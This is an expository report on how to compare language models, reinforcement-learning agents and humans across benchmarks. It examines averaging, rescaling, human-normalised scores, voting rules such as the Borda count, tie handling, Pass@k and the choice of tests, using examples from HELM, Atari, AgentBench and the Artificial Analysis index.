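# Comparing language models, reinforcement-learning agents and humans by ranking them across different benchmarks

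## The entrants, the benchmarks and what a common scale would mean

Researchers measure artificial intelligence systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or video games, with a rule for scoring performance. Each benchmark has its own unit of score, such as the percentage of correct answers or the points earned in a game. People nevertheless want a single ranking across many benchmarks that covers very different kinds of systems, and sometimes humans as well. One way to produce it is to keep only each benchmark's ranking from best to worst, without the size of the gaps, and then use a further rule to combine these rankings into one. The idea comes from elections, and researchers who use it often call the ranking from one benchmark a vote.

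We use "entrant" to mean any language model, reinforcement-learning agent, person or group of people being compared. Entrants take tests in such different ways that each kind is worth examining before we rank them.

### Three kinds of entrant

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. It can answer an exam question directly, but to play a game it needs a program, usually called a harness. The harness puts the state of the game into text (or passes on a screenshot, for models that accept images), sends it to the model and turns the reply into a move. Berseth (2026) tested two harnesses on *Agentick*, a collection of 37 small grid-world tasks. The first showed the model the current state and asked for the number of an action. The second asked for a short piece of reasoning before the action, which raised the models' scores three-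 to tenfold. The models had no practice on the tasks in either case.

With differences of that size, it matters whether the entrant is the model or the model plus its harness. The position paper *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out that some benchmarks compare bare models under one reference harness while others compare complete systems, and recommends that leaderboards specify which they compare. Even a shared harness may suit one family of models better than another.

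A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions in an environment to earn more of a numerical reward. It usually trains in the same environment in which it is later scored. Berseth's example is PPO, a standard learning algorithm, which received the tasks as small greyscale images. Berseth trained a fresh copy for every task at each of four difficulty levels, producing 148 separate policies, or learned rules for choosing actions. The scores in the "PPO" row of the results therefore come from many policies trained by the same procedure. They also depend on the amount of training. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the play of a purpose-built reference program, PPO averaged 0.226 after 500,000 steps per policy and 0.287 after 2 million. GPT-5 mini, a language model, scored 0.309 without any training on the tasks.

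Some entrants fall between language models and reinforcement-learning agents. The best average in Berseth's results, 0.447, came from a small language model further trained on 250,000 examples of the reference program's play. This model was therefore trained for the test, much as a reinforcement-learning agent is.

People bring a lifetime of experience with doors, keys and other games. They also improve with practice and get tired, so testers have to decide how much practice to allow. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 106 people play short video games from a set of 100 modelled on popular titles from Apple's App Store and Steam. Each person played ten games, once each, for two minutes per game, so each game had roughly ten players. The human entrant in the results is the median score on each game, so it is as much a composite as the PPO row.

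Seven language models that accept images played the same games under different conditions from the people. A harness paused the game every second while the model chose its next moves, and the model could keep notes on a scratchpad. Two minutes of play took the models 12 to 18 times as long as it took the people. The models also had three runs at each game, while each person had one. It is hard to say whether these conditions favour or handicap the models, because a pause gives a model time to think, but it may react late if it can act only on what it saw a second ago. Any ranking of people and models on these games applies to play under these conditions.

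### The table of results

Once every entrant has attempted every task, the results fit into a table with one row per entrant and one column per task. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) gives an example in which the entrants are four versions of C4.5, a program that learns to sort cases into classes, and the tasks are 14 data sets. One version keeps two settings, m and cf, at fixed values, and the others tune one or both of them. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a program separates two classes, with 1.0 being perfect and 0.5 no better than chance. Here are four of the 14 columns, with each version's rank in parentheses and its average rank over all 14 at the end.

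| Entrant | adult | breast cancer | cmc | wine | Average rank, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 0.763 (4) | 0.599 (1) | 0.628 (4) | 0.957 (3) | 3.143 |
| C4.5, m tuned | 0.768 (3) | 0.591 (2) | 0.661 (1) | 0.978 (1) | 2.000 |
| C4.5, cf tuned | 0.771 (2) | 0.590 (3) | 0.654 (3) | 0.946 (4) | 2.893 |
| C4.5, both tuned | 0.798 (1) | 0.569 (4) | 0.657 (2) | 0.970 (2) | 1.964 |

The untuned program comes first on the breast cancer data and last on two of the other three. Rankings normally differ in this way from column to column, which is why combining the columns requires a rule.

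A column of scores can cover a single item, such as one sentence to translate, or a whole task, a distinction drawn in *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022). Ranking entrants item by item gives thousands of rankings to combine, each with little weight, while ranking them task by task gives a handful with more weight each. The paper also counts the method of aggregation as part of a benchmark, along with the data sets and metrics. This report leaves it out of the definition because the method of aggregation is in dispute here.

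Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, distinguish between testing agents on tasks and having them compete against each other, as in chess or Go. When agents compete, both the rows and the columns of the table list entrants rather than tasks, and each cell holds the share of games that the row's entrant wins against the column's. This seems like an easy way to compare people with machines, since both can play the same game and their scores don't have to be converted to a common unit.

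A win rate depends on the opposition. PokéLLMon, a language-model agent for Pokémon battles, won 49% of its games on a public website where people play each other, but this is weak evidence that it plays as well as an average human. The site pairs opponents of similar strength, and as *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) explains, almost any player who is not well below human level will win about half the time there.

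### An order, a rating or an ability

People who ask for a common scale may want any of three things. The least demanding is an order, which only places X above Y.

A rating goes further. It is a number fitted to comparisons, from which one can read off a ranking, and the distances between ratings are supposed to mean something. In the Elo system, familiar from chess, they translate into chances of winning:

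P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of Y − rating of X) / 400))

The language-model agent in *PokéChamp* (Karten et al., 2025) won 76% of its Pokémon battles against the strongest earlier language-model bot. Under the rating formula, that win rate corresponds to a gap of 200 points. The formula uses only the gaps between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would not change the predicted win rates. The agent's projected rating against human players was 1300 to 1500, which would place it between the top 30% and the top 10% of competitors. These ratings put people and programs on a common scale, but they cover only one game and don't predict how either would do in an exam.

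The third thing is a measured ability, a property of the entrant that explains its scores across tasks and would predict its score on a task it has not tried. Most readers of a leaderboard probably think it shows this. Balduzzi and colleagues give the simplest version, in which an entrant's score on a task equals the entrant's skill minus the task's difficulty. If that held exactly, the gap between any two entrants would be the same on every task. Every column of the table would then rank the entrants in the same order, so a voting rule would be unnecessary.

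In real tables, entrants rarely rank in the same order in every column. In *Agentick*, the fine-tuned language model led on navigation, planning, reasoning and memory, but GPT-5 mini led on generalization and PPO led on multi-agent tasks. Chance can explain some reversals between columns, especially where scores are close. If reversals persist after more testing, a single skill number per entrant cannot reproduce them, but a statistical model that gives each entrant several abilities might.

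Ranks show only the order of the entrants. An average rank is an average of places, though its decimals can make it look like a rating. In Demšar's table, the top two versions of C4.5 have average ranks of 1.964 and 2.000, which differ by a total of half a place over 14 data sets. These averages don't show how much better one version performed than the other.

Ying and colleagues' headline figure is that the best model reached 8.5% of the human median. This percentage requires a zero point in every game and assumes that a tenth of the human score means much the same in a puzzle as in a racing game. A ranking needs neither. It would put the models behind the median player on most of the games, which may be enough for someone asking whether machines have overtaken people at some set of tasks, but it wouldn't show how far behind they are.

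### From average ranks to voting rules

Machine learning researchers began using ranks well before language models. Demšar credits Brazdil and Soares with using average ranks to compare classification algorithms in 2000, when the field had no settled procedure for comparing several algorithms over several data sets. Demšar reviewed five years of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning and found a mix of pairwise tests and win counts. Few authors averaged scores across data sets, and Demšar thought such averages were meaningless when the data sets were not comparable.

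The recommended replacement was the Friedman test, a 1937 method that checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Applied to the C4.5 table, it detects a difference among the four versions. However, the follow-up test for individual pairs finds no significant difference at the usual 5% level, because two versions' average ranks would have to be 1.25 places apart and the widest gap is 1.18. *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2016) criticizes this follow-up test because its result for two algorithms can depend on which others are included.

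Demšar asked about statistical significance. The comparison with elections came a little later. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Eugster and colleagues, who in 2012 treated each data set as having a preference among algorithms and looked for a consensus. Mersmann and colleagues did something similar for optimization algorithms in 2015.

Language benchmarks followed in 2022. Colombo and colleagues treated each task's ranking of the systems as a vote and looked for the overall ranking that disagrees least with the votes, which they approximated by adding up ranks. On ten sets of real results, this led to different conclusions about the leading systems than averaging scores did. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) applied eight voting rules to the leaderboards of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, and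 of VALUE, which tests understanding of video and language. They argued that combining rankings requires knowing only which system did better on each metric, while adding up scores requires knowing how much a gain on one metric is worth in terms of another. The GLUE leaderboard also had a row for human performance, so humans were already ranked as one of 30 candidates.

By then rank-based methods were in common use, though often not described in voting terms. Many language-model leaderboards report a mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a model beats. Gordienko and colleagues point out that this gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it.

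The broadest application so far is Voting-as-Evaluation, which Lanctot and colleagues described in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (posted December 2023, revised January 2025). It treats each task, or each game between entrants, as a voter, so the same method can rank entrants from either task scores or game results. They tried it on reinforcement-learning agents playing Atari video games, 25 language models from the AgentBench benchmark, and human players of the negotiation board game Diplomacy.

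Lanctot and colleagues applied the same method to language models, reinforcement-learning agents and humans, but they did not rank all three against one another. Humans and reinforcement-learning agents appear together only in the Atari data, where they added a human entry and a random player to eight learning agents. That data includes no language models.

Two tables that share an entrant cannot be combined into one ranking if their tasks differ. GPT-5 mini finished slightly ahead of PPO in *Agentick* and far behind the median person in *AI GameStore*, but this does not establish an overall order of people, GPT-5 mini, then PPO. Ying and colleagues did not train PPO on the *AI GameStore* games, and with training it might have beaten the language model or the people. Berseth notes that reinforcement-learning agents have reached superhuman scores in Atari games after practising on them.

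## Why scores from different benchmarks cannot simply be averaged

Averaging each entrant's scores, the simplest way to get one ranking from a table of results, can give a different order when the units of one benchmark change. Suppose entrant X gets 80% on an exam and 200 points in a video game, while entrant Y gets 60% and 900 points. Y leads with an average of 480 to X's 140. If the game counted its points in thousands, their game scores would be 0.2 and 0.9, and X would lead with an average of 40.1 to Y's 30.45. X leads whenever the unit is larger than 35 points, and we cannot work out the right unit from anything about the entrants.

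Rankings avoid this problem because changing the units doesn't change the fact that X won the exam and Y won the game. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* lists not having to rescale scores among the benefits of voting, and objects to Nash averaging, a game-theoretic rating method, partly because it needs comparable scores. But rankings also discard the size of the gaps between scores, so it is worth checking first whether rescaling can make an average meaningful.

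### How the scores differ

Scoring scales can differ widely, as Atari games show. *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, reports that an enhanced version of Rainbow, an older agent, scored 12,422 points in BattleZone and 14 in Breakout, while the paper's own agent scored 4,880 and 17. The new agent's three-point lead in Breakout is about a fifth of Rainbow's score there, but in an average of raw points it would count for almost nothing against a deficit of more than 7,500 in BattleZone.

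Even when all scores run from 0 to 1, some tests can influence the mean more than others. In September 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models ranked language models by their mean score on five tests with very long inputs. In one test, models summarized a novel and were scored on how much their wording overlapped with a reference summary. They scored between 0.110 and 0.176 on this test, and between 0.72 and 0.97 on multiple-choice questions about novels. Because the mean covered five tests, moving from the lowest score to the highest added 0.013 to a model's mean in summarizing and 0.05 in multiple choice. Llama 4 Scout had the best summary score but finished eighth overall.

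Some measures are also better when they are lower. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives sample results for one model, with 0.571 for exact matches, 0.221 for calibration error (the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy) and 0.147 for running time. An average of these would rise if the model became slower or worse calibrated. Gordienko and colleagues flip the sign of measures such as time and length so that higher is better, but this doesn't determine how many seconds a correct answer is worth.

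Benchmarks also have different floors and ceilings. Random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question and 10% on a test with ten. Strong entrants all score just below 100% on an easy exam, so the exam barely affects their order in the average. Many games have no maximum score, so one enormous score can outweigh all the others in the average.

Averaging also ignores differences in difficulty. A point may be much harder to earn on one benchmark than on another, but an average counts both equally. It gives the same credit for moving from 50% to 51% as for moving from 98% to 99%, although the second step halves the number of errors. A hard benchmark isn't a problem if it just lowers everyone's score, because all the averages fall together. Item response theory addresses differences in difficulty by estimating the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each entrant.

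The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Stanford CRFM measured 0.553 for Qwen2.5 72B, while two other leaderboards listed 0.514 and 0.716. Testers can use different prompts and rules for extracting answers, so the differences between scores in a table assembled from several sources partly reflect how each tester ran the benchmark.

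### Rescaling and its hidden weights

Most repairs replace each score s with (s − a)/b, where a and b are constants for that benchmark. If X scores x₁, x₂ and so on, and Y scores y₁, y₂ and so on, the gap between their averages over n benchmarks becomes

(1/n) × [(x₁ − y₁)/b₁ + (x₂ − y₂)/b₂ + … + (xₙ − yₙ)/bₙ]

Suppose we rescale each benchmark's scores by subtracting a constant a and dividing by a constant b before averaging them. Subtracting a from everyone's score never changes the order of the averages, so only b can affect the ranking. Choosing b therefore amounts to choosing how much the benchmark counts.

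| Repair | Rescaled score | The benchmark counts for more when |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max scaling | (s − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) | its range is narrow |
| z-score | (s − mean of entrants) / standard deviation of entrants | the entrants score alike |
| Chance correction | (s − chance) / (1 − chance) | guessing is easy |
| Division by the mean | s / mean of entrants | the entrants score low |
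| Human-normalised score | (s − random) / (human − random) | the human barely beats random play |

Min–max scaling works best when a benchmark has natural limits. WildBench, a test of conversation, is scored from 1 to 10, and Stanford CRFM converts the scores with (s − 1)/9. Scaling by natural limits would not help with the summaries, whose scores can already run from 0 to 1 but use only a small part of that range. It is also impossible for a game with no maximum score. Testers can instead use the worst and best scores among the entrants as the limits, but then the result depends on who enters. With only X and Y, each gets a 1 on one test and a 0 on the other, so they tie. If a third entrant scored 40% and 200 points, the range of exam scores would widen and Y would lead by 0.75 to 0.5. If the third entrant instead scored 70% and 7,200 points, Y's 900 points would be scaled to 0.1 and X would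 lead by 0.5 to 0.05.

A z-score measures how many standard deviations an entrant's score is from the average. It also depends on which entrants are included, and it gives every benchmark the same spread, whether or not the differences between entrants matter. Three entrants with 90%, 91% and 92% on one test get the same z-scores as three with 30%, 60% and 90% on another, so a one-point gap that may be luck counts as much as a thirty-point gap.

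Chance correction sets random guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. CRFM reports that Mistral 7B scored 27.9% on MMLU-Pro, whose questions typically have ten options. After correction this becomes 0.20, while the same 27.9% on a four-option test would become 0.04. The method assumes that an entrant who doesn't know the answer still makes a valid guess. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) note in *HELM Lite*, an earlier Stanford leaderboard, that models sometimes lost marks for giving a correct answer in the wrong format. A model that does this often enough can score below chance, and so get a negative corrected score, despite giving correct answers.

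AgentBench, a set of tasks for language-model agents, divides each score by the mean score on its task. If the models average 5% on one task and 50% on another, each extra percentage point on the first adds 0.2 to a model's score, while each extra point on the second adds 0.02. The hardest tasks therefore count the most, including any that are hard because of a bug or an unclear instruction. AgentBench reuses the means from its original set of models, so adding new models doesn't change the weights, but the weights still reflect what those first models found difficult.

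### Dividing by a human

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually convert Atari points into human-normalised scores, for which *EVaDE* (2025) gives the standard formula:

human-normalised score = (entrant's score − random play's score) / (human score − random play's score)

A score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches the human. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) compares this to min–max scaling, though the "maximum" here is the human's score, which entrants can exceed.

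The ranking of two agents can depend on which human's scores are used as the reference. For example, random play might score 0 and the human 100 in each of two games. Agent P scores 300 in the first game and 50 in the second, and agent Q scores 100 in the first and 200 in the second.

| | P, game 1 | P, game 2 | P, mean | Q, game 1 | Q, game 2 | Q, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores 100 in both games | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
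| Human scores 300 in game 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.17 |

Switching from the first human to the second as the reference moves Q ahead of P, although neither agent has played any differently. The order changes once the reference human's score in the first game passes about 133, which is one-third higher than the first human's. On Atari, the usual reference is a professional games tester, and a different tester could have produced a different order of agents.

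A low human reference score also inflates the results. In Boxing, the usual reference scores are about 0 for random play and 12 for the human, so the NASDAQ agent's 75 points convert to a normalized score of about 6.2. That is roughly a quarter of the sum of the agent's normalized scores over 26 games, which average 0.93. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Boxing, Breakout and Krull as games that are relatively easy for learning agents and would otherwise raise the mean disproportionately.

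*Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a version of its results with every human-normalised score clipped to between 0 and 1. Clipping prevents one game from dominating, but it treats all superhuman performances as equal. It also reverses both results in the example. With the first human, the clipped means are 0.75 for P and 1.00 for Q. With the second, they are 0.75 for P and 0.67 for Q.

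Rankings by geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, don't depend on the choice of unit. Counting points in thousands divides everyone's geometric mean by the same amount, so the order doesn't change. In the example, Q beats P whatever the human scores are, because 100 × 200 is more than 300 × 50. But a single zero makes an entrant's geometric mean zero, and the method is unsuitable for negative scores, which some games produce. The choice of mean also matters on language benchmarks. When Rofin and colleagues compared geometric and arithmetic means on GLUE, both gave the same top seven systems, but agreement over the full ranking was only 0.56 on Kendall's tau, where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relation.

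### Medians and interquartile means

Another way to limit the effect of extreme scores is to use the median, which is the middle score when an agent's games are sorted from worst to best. An agent could double its scores in its best ten games without changing its median, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* warns that developers can raise the median by tuning an algorithm for the games near the middle.

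The median is also unreliable when each agent has only a few training runs. Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained each algorithm 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and compared the results with those from smaller samples of runs. For the algorithm SPR, the median from five runs differed by 0.03 from the median from 100 runs. SPR's average improvement over a rival was 0.08, so using few runs could account for more than a third of an apparent improvement.

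They recommended the interquartile mean instead. It pools the human-normalised scores from every run of every game, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and five runs per game, it averages about 65 of the 130 scores, so it uses far more of the data than the median and still resists outliers. Researchers still use it, for example in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026).

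The interquartile mean still depends on the human baseline, because it is calculated from the same human-normalised scores. It also drops each agent's best and worst results, so two agents' interquartile means may cover different games. An agent can fail completely on a few games without any penalty.

The mean, median and interquartile mean can rank the same agents differently. In *NASDAQ*, the paper's own agent beats SPR on the mean (0.93 to 0.65) but loses on the median (0.34 to 0.42). In *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), a variant of the IMPALA algorithm beats the original on the mean (18.01 to 16.55), is about level on the median (2.36 to 2.33) and loses on the interquartile mean (2.69 to 3.17). Both means in the second paper are more than seven times the medians, which suggests that a few games with very high scores account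 for much of each mean.

Researchers can also plot the share of runs that exceed each human-normalised score, as *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* does. The plot shows the whole distribution of scores, but it doesn't rank two agents whose curves cross.

### An index in use in 2026

Despite these problems, averages remain common on language-model leaderboards. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, is a weighted average of nine evaluations. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 weights four categories equally: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

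Its design deals with several of the obstacles above. None of the nine evaluations is multiple choice, so guessing earns little. The hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, is subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. The evaluations still differ in strictness. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for completing some of a task's objectives, while GDP.pdf requires an answer to meet every criterion.

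One component of the index, AA-Briefcase, tests long office projects and produces an Elo rating, which has no natural zero or maximum. Artificial Analysis converts the rating with (Elo − 500)/2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 rating points, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 64% of comparisons, becomes 0.05. In the index, it counts as much as a lead of five percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test with the same 15% weight. The firm chose this conversion, and dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled the influence of AA-Briefcase.

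Elo ratings can change as new models enter, which would change the index too. Artificial Analysis prevents this by freezing each model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index. This keeps the scores stable, but the ratings of models added months apart may be based on comparisons with different sets of models.

The index also changes when its publisher replaces the tests. Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of language-model designs, keeps scores from version 4.3.2 and version 5.0 separate for this reason. A total can also combine very different scores. In the gallery, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. If the publisher had given science half the weight and split the rest evenly, its total would have been about 22.

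### Why HELM switched, and the case for averaging

Stanford's HELM project has tried both averaging scores and ranking models by mean win rate, which is how often a model outscores another, averaged across benchmarks. Its first leaderboard and HELM Lite used the mean win rate. Liang and colleagues conceded that average scores are easier to understand and are meaningful without reference to other models, but called averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". HELM Lite mixed exact matches with measures of word overlap and translation quality, and a win rate makes sense across all of them. However, they wrote that a win rate depends on the full set of models compared.

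In March 2025 Stanford CRFM switched from win rates to mean scores for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. It explained that a model's win rate depends on which other models are included, and that tiny changes in score can reverse ranks and so change the win rate. The switch was easier to defend for HELM Capabilities than it would have been for HELM Lite, because four of the five benchmarks already produced some form of accuracy and WildBench needed only the conversion described above.

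HELM's new method, which averages scores, rewarded large margins. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, mainly because of a high score on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-style problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on two of the other benchmarks but finished just behind with 0.674. HELM is now in maintenance mode, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* documentation, so the project may not reconsider the method.

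CRFM's first reason has experimental support. Rofin and colleagues started with two randomly chosen systems from a leaderboard, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the order of those already ranked. Over 50 repetitions on GLUE, this happened about eight times per repetition under the Borda count, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. It never happened with the arithmetic mean, because adding a system doesn't change the other systems' averages. This holds only if the scale is fixed in advance. If scores are converted to z-scores or rescaled by the minimum and maximum among the systems being compared, a new system can change the order of the others.

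Averages also keep the size of differences. If X beats Y by one percentage point on three exams and loses by 40 points on a fourth, X wins by three votes to one when each exam counts as a vote, but Y's average is more than nine points higher. Most people choosing a model for all four kinds of work would want Y. Rofin and colleagues question whether success on one task should make up for failure on another. It should not for someone who needs a model to meet a minimum standard on every task.

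Averaging makes the most sense when every score is the share of tasks completed and the weights match how often a user faces each kind of task. The weighted average then estimates the share of the user's tasks that the entrant would complete. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* applies this idea in separate indexes for several professions, weighting each capability by how often it appears in real tasks. But in the finance and accounting index, the largest weight, 30%, goes to AA-Briefcase, which is scored by Elo rating rather than by the share of tasks completed.

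## Turning each benchmark into a ranking, and choosing which rankings count

To turn a benchmark into a ranking, a tester sorts the entrants by score and discards the scores. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for Atari by averaging each agent's score in a game over thousands of plays, then ranking the agents by their averages. Each game's ranking is one vote, so a set of 57 games gives 57 votes.

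### What sorting removes

Suppose the tester replaces every score s on a benchmark with f(s), where f is any strictly increasing function, so a higher s always gives a higher f(s). X's new score is above Y's exactly when X's old score was, so the vote stays the same. The function could divide every score by 1,000, or it could change the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, as a logarithm does. Each benchmark could have a different function.

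Human-normalised scores increase strictly with raw scores as long as the human beat random play, so the choice of reference human can't affect the agents' ranking on a game. In the earlier example of agents P and Q, each agent wins one game whichever human is the reference. Clipped scores are an exception, because clipping creates ties.

This argument applies only to the numbers that the tester sorts. These are often averages, so the units of the underlying scores can still affect how a single vote ranks the agents. Suppose agent X scores 100 points in both of its plays of a game, while Y scores 0 and 300. Y leads by an average of 150 to 100. If the game had awarded the square root of those points, X would have led by 10 to about 8.7.

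### What sorting leaves in place

Ranking doesn't correct for better tools, more time or practice on the test. A change of units affects all entrants alike, but these advantages may help only some of them. For example, the gains that language models made in *Agentick* from reasoning before acting could easily move a model past several others.

Differences in procedure may matter less when they apply to everyone being ranked. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* ranked eight Atari agents from two sets of results. In one set, each episode began with a period of forced inaction, and in the other it began with moves taken from human players. All nine voting rules in the study gave the same ranking for both.

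Some entrants may also be more familiar with a test than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares rankings of language models on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. The rankings differed when the models took the tests directly, but agreed much more after every model had been prepared in the same way. Some of the original disagreement therefore probably came from differences in familiarity with the tests rather than in mathematical ability.

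A ranking can also accurately reflect a test that measures the wrong thing. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares how language models rank on common-sense tests with how they rank on the practical tasks those tests are supposed to predict. A model's rank typically differed by six or seven places between the two.

### What counts as one vote

A vote can come from a single item, a task, a whole benchmark or a metric, and this choice can change the winner. Suppose entrants X and Y take one exam with 100 questions and two with 10 questions each. On the long exam, X alone is right on 30 questions and Y alone is right on 10. On each short exam, Y alone is right on four and X alone is right on one. They tie on the other questions. X wins by 32 to 18 if each question is a vote, but Y wins by two to one if each exam is a vote.

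Counting each question as a vote gives long exams more influence, which makes sense if an exam's length reflects the importance of its subject. Often the length reflects how easy the questions were to write or collect. Right-or-wrong questions also produce very coarse votes, because all the entrants who got a question right are tied above all those who got it wrong.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* tried two ways of defining a vote on results from Stanford's HELM project. The first analysis had eight votes, one each for accuracy, calibration error, robustness, fairness, efficiency, bias, toxicity and summarization. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 beat or tied with every other model head to head. The second analysis had one vote for each of 39 tasks, which HELM calls scenarios, and another OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, beat every other model head to head.

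Comparing the two analyses doesn't isolate the effect of the unit of voting, because the first used only HELM's core scenarios and, in the second, some models had no score on some scenarios. Changing the unit also changed the weights a great deal. Accuracy had one vote in eight in the first analysis, while about half the votes in the second came from scenarios scored by exact matches with the right answer. Toxicity fell from one vote in eight to two in 39.

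When entrants play against each other, it is natural to treat each match as one ranking. For Diplomacy, the same paper counted each of 31,049 games as a vote that ranked the seven people who played it.

### Ties

Entrants often tie, especially on easy tests where several get everything right. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* breaks ties by adding small random amounts to the scores. This gives every voting rule a complete ranking, but if ten entrants score 100% on a test, their order is random. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a tie between two language models as half a win for each.

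A tester may also want to treat very close scores as ties. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes one method, which sorts accuracies into buckets one percentage point wide and gives all scores in a bucket the same rank. This can separate two scores that are closer together than two that tie. With buckets that start at whole numbers, 80.1% and 80.9% tie, but 79.9% ranks below 80.1%.

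Calling any gap of less than one point a tie avoids the edges, but the results may not form a ranking, even one with ties. If X scores 80.0%, Y 80.7% and Z 81.4%, then X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but Z beats X. A tester would then need a voting rule that works from head-to-head results.

### How many attempts

The ranking can also depend on how many attempts each entrant gets and whether it remembers the earlier ones. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* includes data on 150 adaptive agents, reinforcement-learning agents trained to work out unfamiliar tasks as they go. They attempted 46 tasks in XLand, a simulated 3D world where tasks can require experimenting, using tools or dividing up work. Each new trial reset the world but not the agent's memory, so the agent could use what it had learned. The data cover 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials, with each score averaged over 250 repetitions.

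The order changed sharply between one trial and two. With one trial, no agent beat all the others head to head. With two, three, five or eight trials, agent 20 did. With 13 trials, agent 119 beat or tied with every other agent. Some of the best agents with one trial were among the worst with more. The paper suggests that agents that adapt well may spend their early trials exploring, which lowers their scores at first. Agent 119 had a type of memory that reached further back, which may be why it did best with 13 trials, when there was most to remember.

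Both orders are valid, because one trial measures how well an agent handles a new task and 13 trials measure how well it learns. Comparing people's first attempts with agents' thirteenth would mix up the two abilities.

Language models usually make repeated attempts without memory of the earlier ones. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) defines two opposite ways to score these attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and Pass-hat@k is the probability that all k are. Suppose model A always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 50% chance on every task. With two attempts per task, B ranks first on Pass@k (75% to 60%), and A ranks first on Pass-hat@k (60% to 25%).

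| Scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| At least one of two correct | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Both of two correct | 0.60 | 0.25 |

As the number of attempts grows, model B's Pass@k approaches 100%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that, in the limit, Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model has any chance of solving. This is useful to know if a program can check the answers and pick out a correct one, but the success rate on a single attempt matters more to someone who will use the first answer unchecked.

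*INFUSER* (2026) reports such a reversal in a comparison of a language model before and after extra training in reasoning. On four sets of mathematics problems, the trained version stayed ahead for up to 128 attempts. On BBEH, a test of general reasoning, the Pass@k curves crossed at four attempts, apparently because training made the answers more consistent but less varied. The comparison left out pure multiple-choice tests, where guessing inflates Pass@k. With four options and ten attempts, random guessing would find the right answer about 94% of the time.

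### The mix of tests

After settling the unit and how to handle ties and attempts, someone still has to choose the tests. Suppose a language model, a human and a game-playing agent take ten tests. Six are text tests, and on each the model ranks first, the human second and the agent third. The other four are games, and on each the order is reversed.

The model beats both the human and the game agent by six votes to four, and it has the highest Borda score, with 12 points. Replacing two of the text tests with games reverses the result.

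| Tests | Model | Human | Game agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 text, 4 games | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 text, 5 games | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 text, 6 games | 8 | 10 | 12 |

With five text tests and five games, all three entrants tie on Borda scores and in every head-to-head comparison. The winner depends only on whether there are more text tests or more games, and nothing about the entrants determines that. The human comes second on every test, so no mix can put the human alone in first place.

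The example is extreme, because all the tests of one kind agree and the two kinds disagree completely. Dehghani and colleagues looked at real results for about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE. The 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks produced six different top models. Almost 60 of the 70 choices gave different results for the top three models in order. The study averaged scores within each set of tasks instead of combining votes, but choosing different tasks would change the votes too.

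They found similar effects elsewhere. On Long Range Arena, which tests how efficiently models handle long inputs, the overall leader didn't come first on any individual task, and leaving out one particular task put another model on top. They also ranked seven learning algorithms in each of 46 Atari games and compared each ranking with the one by median human-normalised score. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was only about 0.49.

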